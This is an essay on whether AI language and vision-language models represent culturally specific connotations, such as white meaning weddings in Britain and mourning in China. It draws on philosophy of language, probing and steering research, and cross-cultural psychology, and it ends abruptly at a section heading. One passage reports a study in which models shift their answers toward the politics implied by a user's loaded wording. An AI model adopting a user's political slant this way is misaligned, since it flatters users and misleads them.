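# Do AI models represent the culturally specific connotations needed to act appropriately across societies?

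## Reference, connotation and symbol

Connotation is the meaning that a word, gesture or image carries beyond the thing it refers to. It includes emotional colouring, the ideas a thing brings to mind, and the customs that make one thing stand for another. Much of it differs between societies, and a person who misjudges it can give offence without saying anything false. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence systems that write, translate, describe photographs and run errands, because their users live in many societies. This raises the questions of whether these systems represent connotation separately from a thing's identity and whether they use it when they act. Neither can be answered clearly without a clear definition of "connotation", because the word has had several meanings.

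In Britain a long white dress suggests a bride, while in China people wear white to funerals. *The Victoria connection*, by the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), traces the British custom to 1840, when Queen Victoria married in white satin instead of the crimson velvet robe of state, and newspapers, fashion plates and advertisements spread the white dress as a model of purity. *The good, the bad, and the red* (Kawai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Chinese custom has entered the vocabulary. The word for a funeral, *báishì*, joins "white" and "matter", while the word for a wedding, *hóngshì*, joins "red" and "matter".

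The *reference* of a word, gesture or image is what it picks out or depicts, regardless of what people feel about it or associate with it. A photograph of a white dress depicts a white dress in both Leeds and Xi'an, and any difference in what it suggests to people in the two cities is a difference in connotation.

### Three kinds of connotation

Lists of colour meanings tend to mix different kinds of meaning. According to *An experimental study of gender and cultural differences in hue preference*, white is a colour of happiness and purity in the United States, Australia and New Zealand but symbolises death in East Asia. Happiness is a feeling, purity is a virtue and death is an event, and a colour does not relate to all of them in the same way.

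*Affective meaning* is how good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive people feel a thing to be, which psychologists measure with rating scales. *Association* is what a word or image brings to mind in members of a group, which researchers measure by the responses people give. A *conventional symbol* stands for something else because a community treats it that way, as keys stand for Saint Peter in Christian art. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished symbols from icons, which work by resemblance, and indices, which work by cause. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between icons and symbols with a photograph of a hand whose thumb and forefinger form a ring. The picture resembles the hand everywhere, but Americans read the gesture as "OK", while people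 in Turkey or Brazil read it as deeply offensive.

These three usually travel together, which is why people confuse them, but each can move while the others stay put.

Two studies bear on whether a funeral custom makes a colour feel bad. In *A machine learning approach to quantify the specificity of colour–emotion associations*, Jonauskaite, Wicker and colleagues (2019) asked 711 people in China, Germany, Greece and the UK to link 12 colour words with 20 emotion words. Chinese participants linked white with negative emotions more often than the others did, so the reported associations follow the custom, at least in part. Kawai and colleagues tried to measure the feeling without asking about it. Their participants sorted items as positive or negative as fast as they could while the items' colour varied. If white feels good to someone and red feels bad, they should sort positive items faster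 in white and negative items faster in red. If mourning had made white feel bad in China, that advantage should be smaller or reversed there.

White's positive connotation did not reverse among the Chinese participants. In the second experiment, which used coloured silhouettes and 223 people, the difference between the Chinese and German-speaking groups was not significant (p = 0.099). This is weak evidence that the groups respond alike, because the data favoured "no difference" over "difference" by only about two to one, and the test compared white with red on a screen, without garments or funerals. Still, the result is consistent with a society burying its dead in white while its members find the colour pleasant. Jonauskaite and colleagues also cite an older survey by Adams and Osgood in which people in 23 countries rated white as positive.

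Feelings can also vary while customs stay the same. Among Austrians in the first experiment of Kawai and colleagues, red came out more positive when the other colour was white than when it was green, although the researchers did not directly compare the two conditions statistically. Austrian customs were the same in both. Similarly, one mourner may find a white robe consoling while her brother cannot bear to see it, though both understand that it signifies a death in the family.

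People who follow the same custom can also associate different things with it. In a 2015 interview in USC Digital Folklore Archives' *White is a "Mourning Color"*, a 20-year-old American student explains why Indians wear white to funerals. The student says white is the colour of barren soil, sand and ghosts, whereas black and red soils are fertile and therefore good. A family in Xi'an can follow the same rule about funeral clothes without thinking of soil. The interview is evidence about only one person, but it is enough to show that a custom is distinct from its associations.

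The white wedding dress is the reverse case, in which the symbol has weakened but the association survives. According to the V&A's *Wedding colour*, before 1840 it was quite usual for a bride in Britain to wear red, pink, blue, brown or even black. White then came to stand for purity. Today, the V&A suggests, a bride who chooses white is arguably after "a resonating cultural image" and isn't claiming to be innocent. Within one society, the meaning of the white dress has changed, though it still brings weddings to mind as strongly as ever.

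### Mill, Frege and Barthes

Philosophers and critics use "connotation" for quite different things, and one classic use is close to the opposite of the everyday one.

John Stuart Mill gave "connotation" a technical sense in *A System of Logic* (1843), in a passage that The Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation* reprints. For Mill, a general name *denotes* the things it applies to and *connotes* the attributes that make it apply to them. "White" denotes snow, paper and the foam of the sea, and connotes whiteness. "Man" denotes Peter, Jane and John, and connotes, among other things, rationality and a certain outward form. Mill says that if explorers found rational animals shaped like elephants, nobody would call them men. Proper names connote nothing. Dartmouth may owe its name to its place at the mouth of the Dart, but the town could keep the name if an earthquake moved the river. Since "white"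 connotes whiteness, mourning is not part of its connotation in Mill's sense, in China or anywhere else. Connotation in his sense is the core of a word's meaning and determines what the word applies to, whereas connotation in the everyday sense can change completely while the word still applies to the same things.

In Mill's scheme, names connote nothing, so "Tully is Cicero", which uses two names for one Roman, can inform us only about the names themselves (*Language and logic*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The German logician Gottlob Frege met this kind of problem by giving expressions a *sense* as well as a reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, so a person can believe something of one and deny it of the other. Sense is not connotation in the everyday meaning either. For that, Frege had a third notion, *colouring*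 (*Färbung*). His main example, set out in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019), is the pair "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night", which he held to express the same thought and differ only in colouring. He treated "walk", "stroll" and "saunter" in the same way. Colouring is not always emotional. Using "but" instead of "and" hints at a contrast and may stir no feeling.

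The French critic Roland Barthes applied the idea to pictures. His best-known example is an advertisement for Panzani pasta, a photograph of groceries spilling from a half-open string bag in yellows and greens on a red ground. The brand name identifies the firm, and its sound also conveys what Barthes calls "Italianicity", in a passage reproduced in *Barthes Excerpts* (2024). The picture also has two levels of meaning. According to Barthes (1977), in *Image/Music/Text*, a viewer can read the literal level knowing only what an image is, which children learn at about four, and what a tomato, a string bag and a packet of pasta are. The symbolic level requires further, cultural knowledge. His general definition, which City Tech OpenLab quotes, describes connotation as a system that uses the signs of another system as its own signifiers, that is, as the carriers of a further meaning. In the funeral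 example, a shape in white cloth and the concept "white robe" already form a complete sign, and the community uses that whole sign to mean bereavement. Eco and Pezzini, whom Perusset quotes, stress that the elements keep their literal meaning when convention adds the second, so the shape still means "white robe".

By 1973, according to Aberystwyth University, Barthes had concluded that denotation "is not the first meaning, but pretends to be so". His doubt is fair. To somebody in Leeds, "wedding dress" looks like a literal caption for a white gown, but it relies on the British custom of marrying in white. "Long white dress" is a safer literal description. Where people draw the line between reference and connotation depends on their purpose, and some captions will be borderline.

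From here on, "connotation" has the broad meaning derived from Barthes. It covers whatever an expression or image conveys beyond its reference, whether affective meaning, association or conventional symbolism, and so includes Frege's colouring. It excludes Mill's connotation and Frege's sense, because both help determine what a word refers to.

### Hard cases

"Cur" is similar to an ethnic slur, but milder. On the Fregean view, a slur refers to the same people as the neutral name for the group and adds contempt. The philosopher Michael Dummett read Frege as tracing such colouring to private mental images, and found the idea hopeless. Sander replies that this misreads Frege. Even if everybody had both an unkempt and an ordinary image of a dog in mind, only common usage could attach the unkempt one to the word "cur". Common usage also explains why a speaker who bears a group no ill will can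 still insult it by using a slur. Convention therefore fixes a slur's affective meaning, so the kinds of connotation can combine in a single word, although they can also occur separately.

Slurs, however, are a problem for the idea of a detachable layer. If "dog" and "cur" share a sense, swapping one for the other in a report of somebody's beliefs should never make a true report false. But a woman may believe that dogs are adorable without believing that curs are. Sander acknowledges this problem and leaves it open. Formal semantics has not solved it either. He notes that Christopher Potts's logic for such extra meanings assumes that no single word contributes both a descriptive and an expressive part, so it can handle "damn" but not "cur". Whichever theory is right, the two words still refer to the same animals, which is all the definition of reference requires.

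"Cruel" is a harder case because it both describes an act and condemns it, and no neutral word picks out the same acts, as "dog" does for "cur". Mill discusses a similar problem with the word "fault". He says slowness in a horse is a fault, and "fault" connotes hurtfulness. If the slowness weren't hurtful, the word would no longer apply, so the evaluation helps fix the reference. Philosophers disagree about whether the description in "cruel" can be separated from the judgement. When comparing societies, it helps to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. People may apply "cruel" to the same acts but feel more or less strongly about them, which is a difference in affective meaning. Or they may detest cruelty equally but disagree about whether a bullfight is cruel, which is a difference in what the word picks out. The white garment is a poor guide to the second kind, because everyone agrees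 on what the garment is.

The definition excludes purely private associations. A widower may be unable to look at white because it reminds him of the walls of a hospital room. His reaction is real, but it isn't evidence of what white means in his society. Frege made a similar point about mental pictures: two people who hear the word "horse" may imagine different animals, but the word means the same for both. Whether an association counts as private depends on how many people share it. The student who linked white with barren soil spoke of what "we" and "us" think, and may have been reporting a shared idea or a family's own explanation. Finding out which would require responses from many people.

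### Language models and vision-language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train on text. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The model can learn connotations from text without anyone labelling them. The word "white" appears near "bride" in English novels and near funerals in Chinese news reports, and a model's knowledge of either custom comes largely from such patterns. A *vision-language model* takes images and text together and relates them or answers in both. One part of the network turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the rest of the network processes along with the words. Developers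 train it largely on pictures paired with text.

Much therefore depends on who wrote the text. For *MELLA*, Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a training set of image-text pairs in eight languages, from Arabic to Vietnamese. For about 2.7 million images, they kept the alt-text, the short description that a web author attaches to a picture, in the language of the site. For another 4.1 million, they had a model describe in English only what was visible, then machine-translated the description. Such a description of a Chinese funeral would mention people in white robes but not mourning, and translating it would not add the mourning. A local author might have written "funeral". Gao and colleagues therefore argue that cultural knowledge of images depends on native image-text pairs and cannot come from translation alone. But native alt-text is on average about one-eighteenth as long as the generated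 descriptions, and people seldom explain what a white robe means to readers who share their culture.

To state the problem, Gao and colleagues borrow from Barthes and write the meaning μ of an image I as a pair:

μ(I) = (μ_den(I), μ_con(I))

Gao and colleagues distinguish denotation, what is explicitly visible in an image, from connotation, which for them covers the cultural knowledge, identities and social significance that go with it. Yadav and colleagues use the same distinction, alongside the art historian Erwin Panofsky's levels of pictorial meaning. The distinction is a useful reminder that a correct description of an image can leave out its cultural meaning. But Gao and colleagues illustrate connotation with a photograph of a man in Arab dress. A standard model cannot name him, a more fluent model describes his clothes, and a culturally trained model identifies him as Prince Abdullah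 bin Bandar. Who a picture shows is a question of reference. A model could identify every prince correctly without knowing how viewers regard them or what white connotes at funerals.

The notation also leaves out whose connotation it is. μ_con takes only the image as input, and language appears later, in the functions that produce the model's answer, where it determines the language of that answer. Read literally, the white dress has one connotation, which the model may then express in English or in Chinese. Using language to stand in for the audience would not be enough either. In the red–green version of the sorting test, Kawai and colleagues found that participants in Macau responded more like Austrians than like mainland Chinese, even though both the Macau and mainland groups worked with Chinese words. Pooling everyone also hides cultural differences. The review *Do we feel colours?*,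 which covers 128 years of research, matches sadness with blue, purple, brown, grey and black, and white with happiness, relief and hope, so the Chinese link between white and sadness does not appear in the pooled results.

The setting is missing as well. A family in Xi'an that wears white to a funeral does not see a doctor's white coat as a sign of mourning, and a bride there may wear a white gown for her photographs and a red one for the banquet. Something like μ_con(I, a, s), where a is the audience and s is the setting, would at least allow for the facts that decide whether a white dress is a good suggestion.

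## What counts as representing a connotation

A model that contained something like μ_con(I, a, s) could associate a white robe with mourning for a family in Xi'an at a funeral, and with something else for a couple in Leeds at a fancy-dress party. Good answers alone can't show that a model works this way. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the general point with the example of Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven before. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street or followed a rule that happened to work, such as always turning right. Failing to reach the school wouldn't show that she lacked a map either, because a driver with a perfect map can meet a closed road.

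So researchers look inside the model, which requires a standard for what counts as representing a connotation. In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state of a network, and by that definition models trivially represent connotation. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter conditions. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but the map doesn't represent the ink because people don't use that information to navigate. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. This condition lets us explain a model's congratulations to a widow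 as the result of mistaking her robe for a wedding dress.

For connotation, these requirements need two additions, one for reference and one for culture. That gives four conditions:

1. *Readable.* The hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for its input at each layer, carry the connotation. A model fails if nothing in them distinguishes a robe at a funeral from a robe at a costume party.
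2. *Separable.* The connotation can change while the reference stays put, and the other way round. A model fails if "cur" differs from "dog" inside it only as "wolf" does, as the name of a slightly different animal.
3. *Culturally specific.* The connotation belongs to the right audience. A model fails if it blends the bride and the mourner into one vaguely solemn white, or if it applies the British reading to everybody.
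4. *Used.* The output depends on the connotation. A model fails if mourning is there to be read in its hidden states and it congratulates the widow anyway.

### Training a probe

The usual test of readability is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Suppose they want to know whether a model distinguishes mourning from celebration in sentences about white clothes. They collect several thousand sentences and have Chinese readers label each one. They then run every sentence through the model and save the hidden state at one layer, which in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of "mourning". Training adjusts the weights to bring the probe's predictions closer to the readers' labels, but leaves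 the model itself unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on labeled sentences they left out of training.

If it does well, the hidden state R carries information about the label z, in the sense of

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the hidden state and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If R and z are unrelated, looking doesn't help and the difference is zero.

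A successful probe can still mislead, because it may be detecting something that merely accompanies the label. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of an early Llama model. The probes worked until the researchers added "not" to the statements, when accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. Similarly, a probe for mourning could succeed by detecting the language if most of the funeral sentences were in Chinese and most of the wedding sentences were in English.

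The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hidden states usually reveal which word the model is reading, so a big enough probe can memorise a list in which "cur" is negative and "puppy" is positive, even if the model makes no such distinction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels too. As the labels mean nothing, the probe can only memorise them. They defined

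selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe, like the one described above, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a percentage point.

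Researchers still check probes by training them on shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained this way on an odd-or-even task scored within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels keep the model's own representations from contributing. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which should make it a poor probe, although other tests had ranked it as the most selective.

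A more basic limit for connotation is that control tasks catch a probe that has memorised a word list, but not one that detects the language, the topic or the animal instead of the connotation. Matched examples are better for catching this second kind of probe. "Dog" and "cur" can refer to the same animal but differ in connotation, and a symbol such as a robe can be tested the same way by placing it in two settings. If researchers also keep the test words out of the probe's training data, the probe can't succeed by memorising a word list.

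### Changing a hidden state

A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the hidden state and observe the output. In the simplest version, they find the direction in which the hidden states for two kinds of input differ and add a vector along it while the model runs. Yetman's example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to identify which player held each square, then changed the hidden state so that it represented one disc as the other player's. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

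The intervention has to change the connotation without changing the reference. If a push towards "mourning" makes the model offer condolences instead of congratulations but still describe the robe as white, the result supports both use and separability. If the model also starts calling the robe a shroud, the push has changed the reference too. Harding guards against this by checking that probes for other properties still give the same predictions after an intervention on one property.

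Probing and intervention can give conflicting results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two vision-language models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In both, a probe with access to the whole hidden state was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. But pushing along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon and no reliable effect in BAGEL, and pushing along sixteen directions at once had no reliable effect in BAGEL either. Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which steering changed the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three different decoding methods had all failed to find the answer.

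A null result is also hard to interpret, because networks are full of redundancy. If either of two directions is enough to produce a behavior, deleting one may change nothing. *Refit the Probe* therefore warns that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information that direction encodes.

### What a model holds and what it reports

A simpler method is to ask the model, but recent work on concreteness suggests that its answers can understate what its hidden states contain. Concreteness is the degree to which a word denotes something people can perceive, and it changes when the word is used figuratively, as "window" is in "window of opportunity". In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) gave four open models sentences from Wikipedia and asked them to rate the concreteness of a noun in each from 1 to 5. They also trained a probe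 on the hidden state just before the model replied. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58 to 0.66, and the probe's at 0.82 to 0.92.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe had learned how people use the scale from about 20,000 rated examples, while the models had been given none. It was also a small neural network, the type that did badly on Hewitt and Liang's check, and Ghosh and Jiang report no control task alongside the correlations. The human ratings were for words in isolation, so a probe could score well without using the sentence. When the models were given the noun without a sentence, the probe reached 0.98.

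A second experiment avoids most of this. GPT-5.1 wrote pairs of sentences that used the same noun, once literally and once figuratively, such as a roof damaged in a storm and a roof on employees' salaries, and human annotators checked them. On 500 pairs, the probe rated the literal uses more concrete than the dictionary-style norm and the figurative uses less concrete, from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards. A memorised word list can't produce that result, because the noun is the same in both sentences. The surrounding words could contribute, though, since "policy" and "salaries" are more abstract than "storm" and "repairs".

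Ghosh and Jiang then found a single direction that separated concrete from abstract uses and pushed the hidden state along it while the models rewrote sentences "clearly and naturally". With a push toward concrete uses, the models turned between 67 and 75 of 100 figurative sentences into literal ones, compared with between 39 and 52 without it. Pushing the other way had a weak effect, turning between 9 and 15 of 100 literal sentences into figurative ones, compared with none without the push. In one steered sentence, a heavy door "battled" a woman's attempts to open it. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the direction may also carry other properties that go along with concreteness.

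Concreteness isn't connotation. The figurative window refers to something different from the literal one, so the change is partly in reference, and no culture is involved. But the method carries over, and so does a reason to distrust direct questions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for cause and effect, where probes could recover which event caused which even though the models' yes-or-no answers failed to express it. However, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "mostly not". A poor answer about white at Chinese funerals is therefore some evidence that a model lacks the connotation, though a probe could show otherwise.

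### Splitting slant from subject

Researchers were trying to capture connotation by computer before today's models existed. The three best-known of these early attempts dealt with English, mostly with American politics in mind.

In *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) described what a verb implies about the people involved. "X violated Y" suggests that the writer blames X and sympathises with Y, and that Y is valuable, was harmed and is distressed. They paid online workers to label 1,000 common verbs for these implications and trained a program to predict such labels from the contexts in which a verb appears. In American news, they found that right-leaning outlets often portrayed Barack Obama as the one who attacks or criticises, while left-leaning outlets portrayed him as the target.

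Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, extended the idea to nouns and adjectives, with labels for social value, politeness, impact, factuality, sentiment and emotion. They derived the labels automatically from older word lists, and 7,578 words received the full set. Among 2,216 pairs of synonyms, 74.3% differed on at least one label. For instance, "weariness" was associated with sadness and "fatigue" wasn't. Human judges agreed 64.2% of the time with the labels they checked, or 90% if only outright opposites count as disagreement. The judges were nine native English speakers at Columbia University, so the lexicon records one audience's connotations, although it doesn't label them as such.

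Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) made the most direct attempt to separate connotation from reference, in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*. They started with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word or short phrase one fixed list of numbers (300 in this paper), with similar lists for phrases used in similar contexts. They found that the words closest to "government-run healthcare" clustered by party as strongly as by policy. They set out to replace the single list with separate lists for denotation and connotation.

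The training needed labels for both connotation and denotation. For connotation, the researchers used partisanship, which was either the speaker's party in the Congressional Record (the transcript of debates in the United States Congress) from 1981 to 2011 or the publisher's leaning in a collection of political news. For denotation, they searched the speeches for bill titles and assumed that a speech naming a bill, and the three speeches after it, were about that bill. This gave 381,847 sentences, each labelled with either one of 1,029 bill titles or one of 41 policy topics. Two further versions used millions of sentences with no denotation label. In those versions, the program had to keep whatever helped it predict neighbouring words, on the theory that any meaning not explained by party must be denotation.

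The method is adversarial, which means that parts of the system train against each other. One component, D, turns the original vector into a denotation vector. Two probes then examine the result, one guessing the bill or topic and the other guessing the party, and both train to guess as well as they can. D trains to help the first and defeat the second:

L_D = σ(ℓ_denotation probe) + σ(ℓ_connotation adversary)

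Here L_D is the quantity that D is trained to minimise, and σ maps each term to the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the topic probe predicts the topic correctly. The second is small when the party probe's predictions are spread evenly across the parties. Another component, C, does the reverse of D, keeping party and discarding topic. A last term penalises the system if the original vector can't be reconstructed from the two new ones, which discourages it from discarding everything except the labels.

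Webson and colleagues used probes four layers deep because they wanted to test whether information had been removed. When they trained against a shallow probe, a deeper one could still recover the political party just as well as before, so the information had only been hidden. A strong probe is therefore the safer choice for showing that information is gone, whereas Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason to use a weak one when showing that a model contains it.

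They measured success by looking at each word's ten nearest neighbours. For strongly partisan words in the version with topic labels, 35% of the neighbours originally shared the word's topic and 76% shared its party. These figures changed to 53% and 59% in the denotation space, and to 7% and 98% in the connotation space. The connotation space therefore lost almost all topic information, while the denotation space kept some party information. For randomly chosen words, the share of neighbours with the same topic rose only from 29% to 31% in the denotation space.

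The sharper test used pairs of phrases, many of them from a leaked memo in which the Republican consultant Frank Luntz recommended wording. The two phrases in each pair should move closer in the denotation space and further apart in the connotation space. The table gives the similarity between the phrases in two of these pairs, where 1 means that their vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The figures for the new spaces are the starting values plus the reported changes.

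| Pair | Training data and denotation label | Original | Denotation space | Connotation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax / death tax | Congress, bill titles | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| | Congress, topics | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| | Congress, no label | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| | News, no label | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| undocumented workers / illegal aliens | Congress, bill titles | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
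| | Congress, topics | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| | Congress, no label | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| | News, no label | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

"Estate tax" and "death tax" behaved almost perfectly in the debates, but with topic labels the pair in the paper's title moved the wrong way in both spaces, possibly because only 2,160 of the labelled sentences were about immigration. Each version with labels moved four of five pairs the right way in the denotation space and three of five in the connotation space. Without labels, the Congress version separated all 13 pairs by connotation but brought only five closer in denotation. The news version moved ten of 11 pairs the right way in both spaces, mostly by tiny amounts.

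Webson and colleagues also built a search engine on the new denotation vectors. With the original vectors, 57% of the results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning sources, and with the new ones the results were almost perfectly balanced. But in a check of ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%, which may partly explain the balance.

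The experiment's connotation label for a word was the party that said it more often, which isn't a feeling, an association or a custom. The sample of highly partisan words from Congress includes "bridges", "gorge" and "joliet", and Joliet is a city in Illinois. The denotation label was also loose, because two words can share a policy topic without referring to the same thing. Even some of the hand-picked pairs differ in reference, since waterboarding is only one kind of interrogation and an undocumented child isn't a worker. Most importantly, the experiment shows that engineers can partly separate slant from subject, but not that a language model separates them unaided, because the two were mixed together in the original vectors.

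Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with matched pairs on a current model, though later work covers parts of it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports probes that read political leaning from parts of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 90% accuracy, and interventions that moved the model's answers left or right. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) is also about finding and steering a partisan direction inside a model. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers kept the question the same but replaced politically loaded terms with rival ones. All seven open models shifted towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by 0.51 to 1.55 points on the study's scale in multiple-choice answers. So slant can be read from current models, and wording affects their answers. But none of these results shows that the reference stayed fixed inside the model while the slant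 changed, and *Framing the Narrative* cautions that its contested terms aren't neutral synonyms.

The last result also shows that the *used* condition is easy to meet. A model that adopts the user's politics in response to a loaded term meets it, because its answer depends on the term's connotation, but a tactful speaker would notice the term and keep her own opinion.

All of this concerns two parties in one country. To run a comparable test for culture, researchers would need expressions or images that stand for the same thing in two societies but have different connotations in each, with labels from members of both. They would also have to vary the audience separately from the language of the prompt, since language doesn't reliably indicate audience. Researchers have also looked for culture neurons, single units whose removal or activity is tied to performance on particular cultures, but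 finding one wouldn't show whether it represents connotations or plain facts.

### Does usage teach connotation better than reference?

A general argument for expecting models to do well here grew out of a dispute about whether a program that learns only from text can learn meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that it can't. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and those intentions concern things outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable that carries messages between two islanders and learns to predict one's replies to the other. It can keep up small talk, but when an islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it has never seen a coconut or a rope.

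Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference is only one, optional part of meaning. "Justice", for example, has no visible referent. People would still recognize a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, by its relations to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts. Text is evidence of those roles because people's concepts shape what they write, much as the moon's path is evidence of gravity because gravity shapes it.

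Piantadosi and Hill's premises suggest a conclusion about connotation, though they don't draw it themselves. If meaning lies partly in relations between concepts, writing contains traces of those relations, and learning to predict text recovers them, then a model should best learn the aspects of meaning that depend most purely on relations. Connotation seems like a good candidate. The octopus needs a coconut to know what "coconut" refers to, but it may be able to learn that "cur" is contemptuous just by noticing that people kick curs and walk dogs. Word embeddings lend this some support, since they picked up partisan slant from usage without being designed to.

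Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus has learned which words appear near "cur" but still doesn't know what contempt is. That is a fair objection to calling this understanding, but the four conditions require only an internal state that encodes the connotation and affects what the model does.

In the same embeddings, a word's slant and subject are learned together from usage and stored in one vector. From a text in which people kick curs, a reader can't tell whether curs are despised dogs or a despised species. So the argument supports the claim that slant can be read from the embeddings much more than the claim that it can be separated from subject.

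The comparison between connotation and reference is also less one-sided than the octopus example suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community that uses the name. They add that models may inherit reference from that community in the same way. Vision-language models are also trained on many pictures of coconuts. For these models, the question is whether the captions contain as much information about what things mean as the pictures do about what things look like.

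One objection to the premise that writing bears traces of connotations is that people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, a problem familiar from alt-text. A defender of the argument can reply that a model can learn a custom without an explanation if, for example, white robes and weeping appear in the same scenes often enough. This reply works less well for things people avoid than for customs they carry out. If nobody in a community brings white flowers to a birthday, its stories about birthdays contain no white flowers, and a model has to learn the taboo from their absence. That absence is weak evidence, because birthday stories also leave out many things that aren't taboo.

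The other objection is that much of the writing about a culture comes from outsiders. The two problems reinforce each other. People explain a custom to those who don't share it, so the plainest statements tend to be in guidebooks, etiquette columns and interviews for foreigners, often in English. The account of Indian funerals and barren soil, for example, came from an American student speaking to an American university's archive. A model that learns from such sources may be able to state that Brazilians find the "OK" gesture offensive but have seen few examples of Brazilians taking offence at it. It would then hold the connotation as a fact about foreigners. That is enough to answer a quiz question, but when the user is Brazilian and never mentions it, it is enough only if the model connects the fact to that user.

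## Emotional colouring and word associations across cultures

Psychologists have long measured two kinds of connotation, emotional colouring and word association, one word at a time. They have results for people in many countries, which researchers can compare with a model's internal representations or its output.

### The semantic differential

In the 1950s the American psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the *semantic differential*, a questionnaire in which people rate a word on scales between opposite adjectives. One scale might have nine positions running from "good, nice" to "bad, awful". Others run from warm to cold, soft to hard, or kind to cruel. People can answer even odd-sounding questions, such as whether winter is kind or cruel, and their answers follow a pattern. They tend to call soft things kind and strong things big.

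The scales overlap, so Osgood used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small set of underlying quantities that would account for the correlations among them. He found three: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive). Three numbers, one for each quantity, can then describe a word's affective meaning. In the colour survey by Adams and Osgood, for example, red was strong and active, black was bad, strong and passive, and white was good but weak.

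Three factors found in English might be specific to English, and translating the English scales would have carried that bias into other languages. The project reported in *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975) therefore collected adjectives from speakers of each language. *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) reports that the three dimensions appeared within all 30 cultures in the project. The researchers also compiled an atlas of ratings for 620 concepts, using four scales per factor. In each community, 40 teenage boys rated each concept, so the atlas is a better guide to how they feel than to how other people do.

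Finding the same factors across cultures doesn't show that people everywhere give words the same connotations. Two cultures can share a factor and still place the same word at opposite ends of it.

The vocabulary of emotion shows a similar mixture. *The Meaning of Emotion*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, compared 2,474 languages by looking for single words that cover two related ideas. It found a common structure along with differences between language families. Inverse, a news site, gives the example of "surprise", which is close to "fear" in Austronesian languages but closer to "hope" and "want" in Tai-Kadai languages. Such differences are partly in what the words refer to, since a word that covers both surprise and fear refers to more than the English word does. Still, a translated emotion word may not keep its place on Osgood's scales.

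### Affective directions in a model's vocabulary

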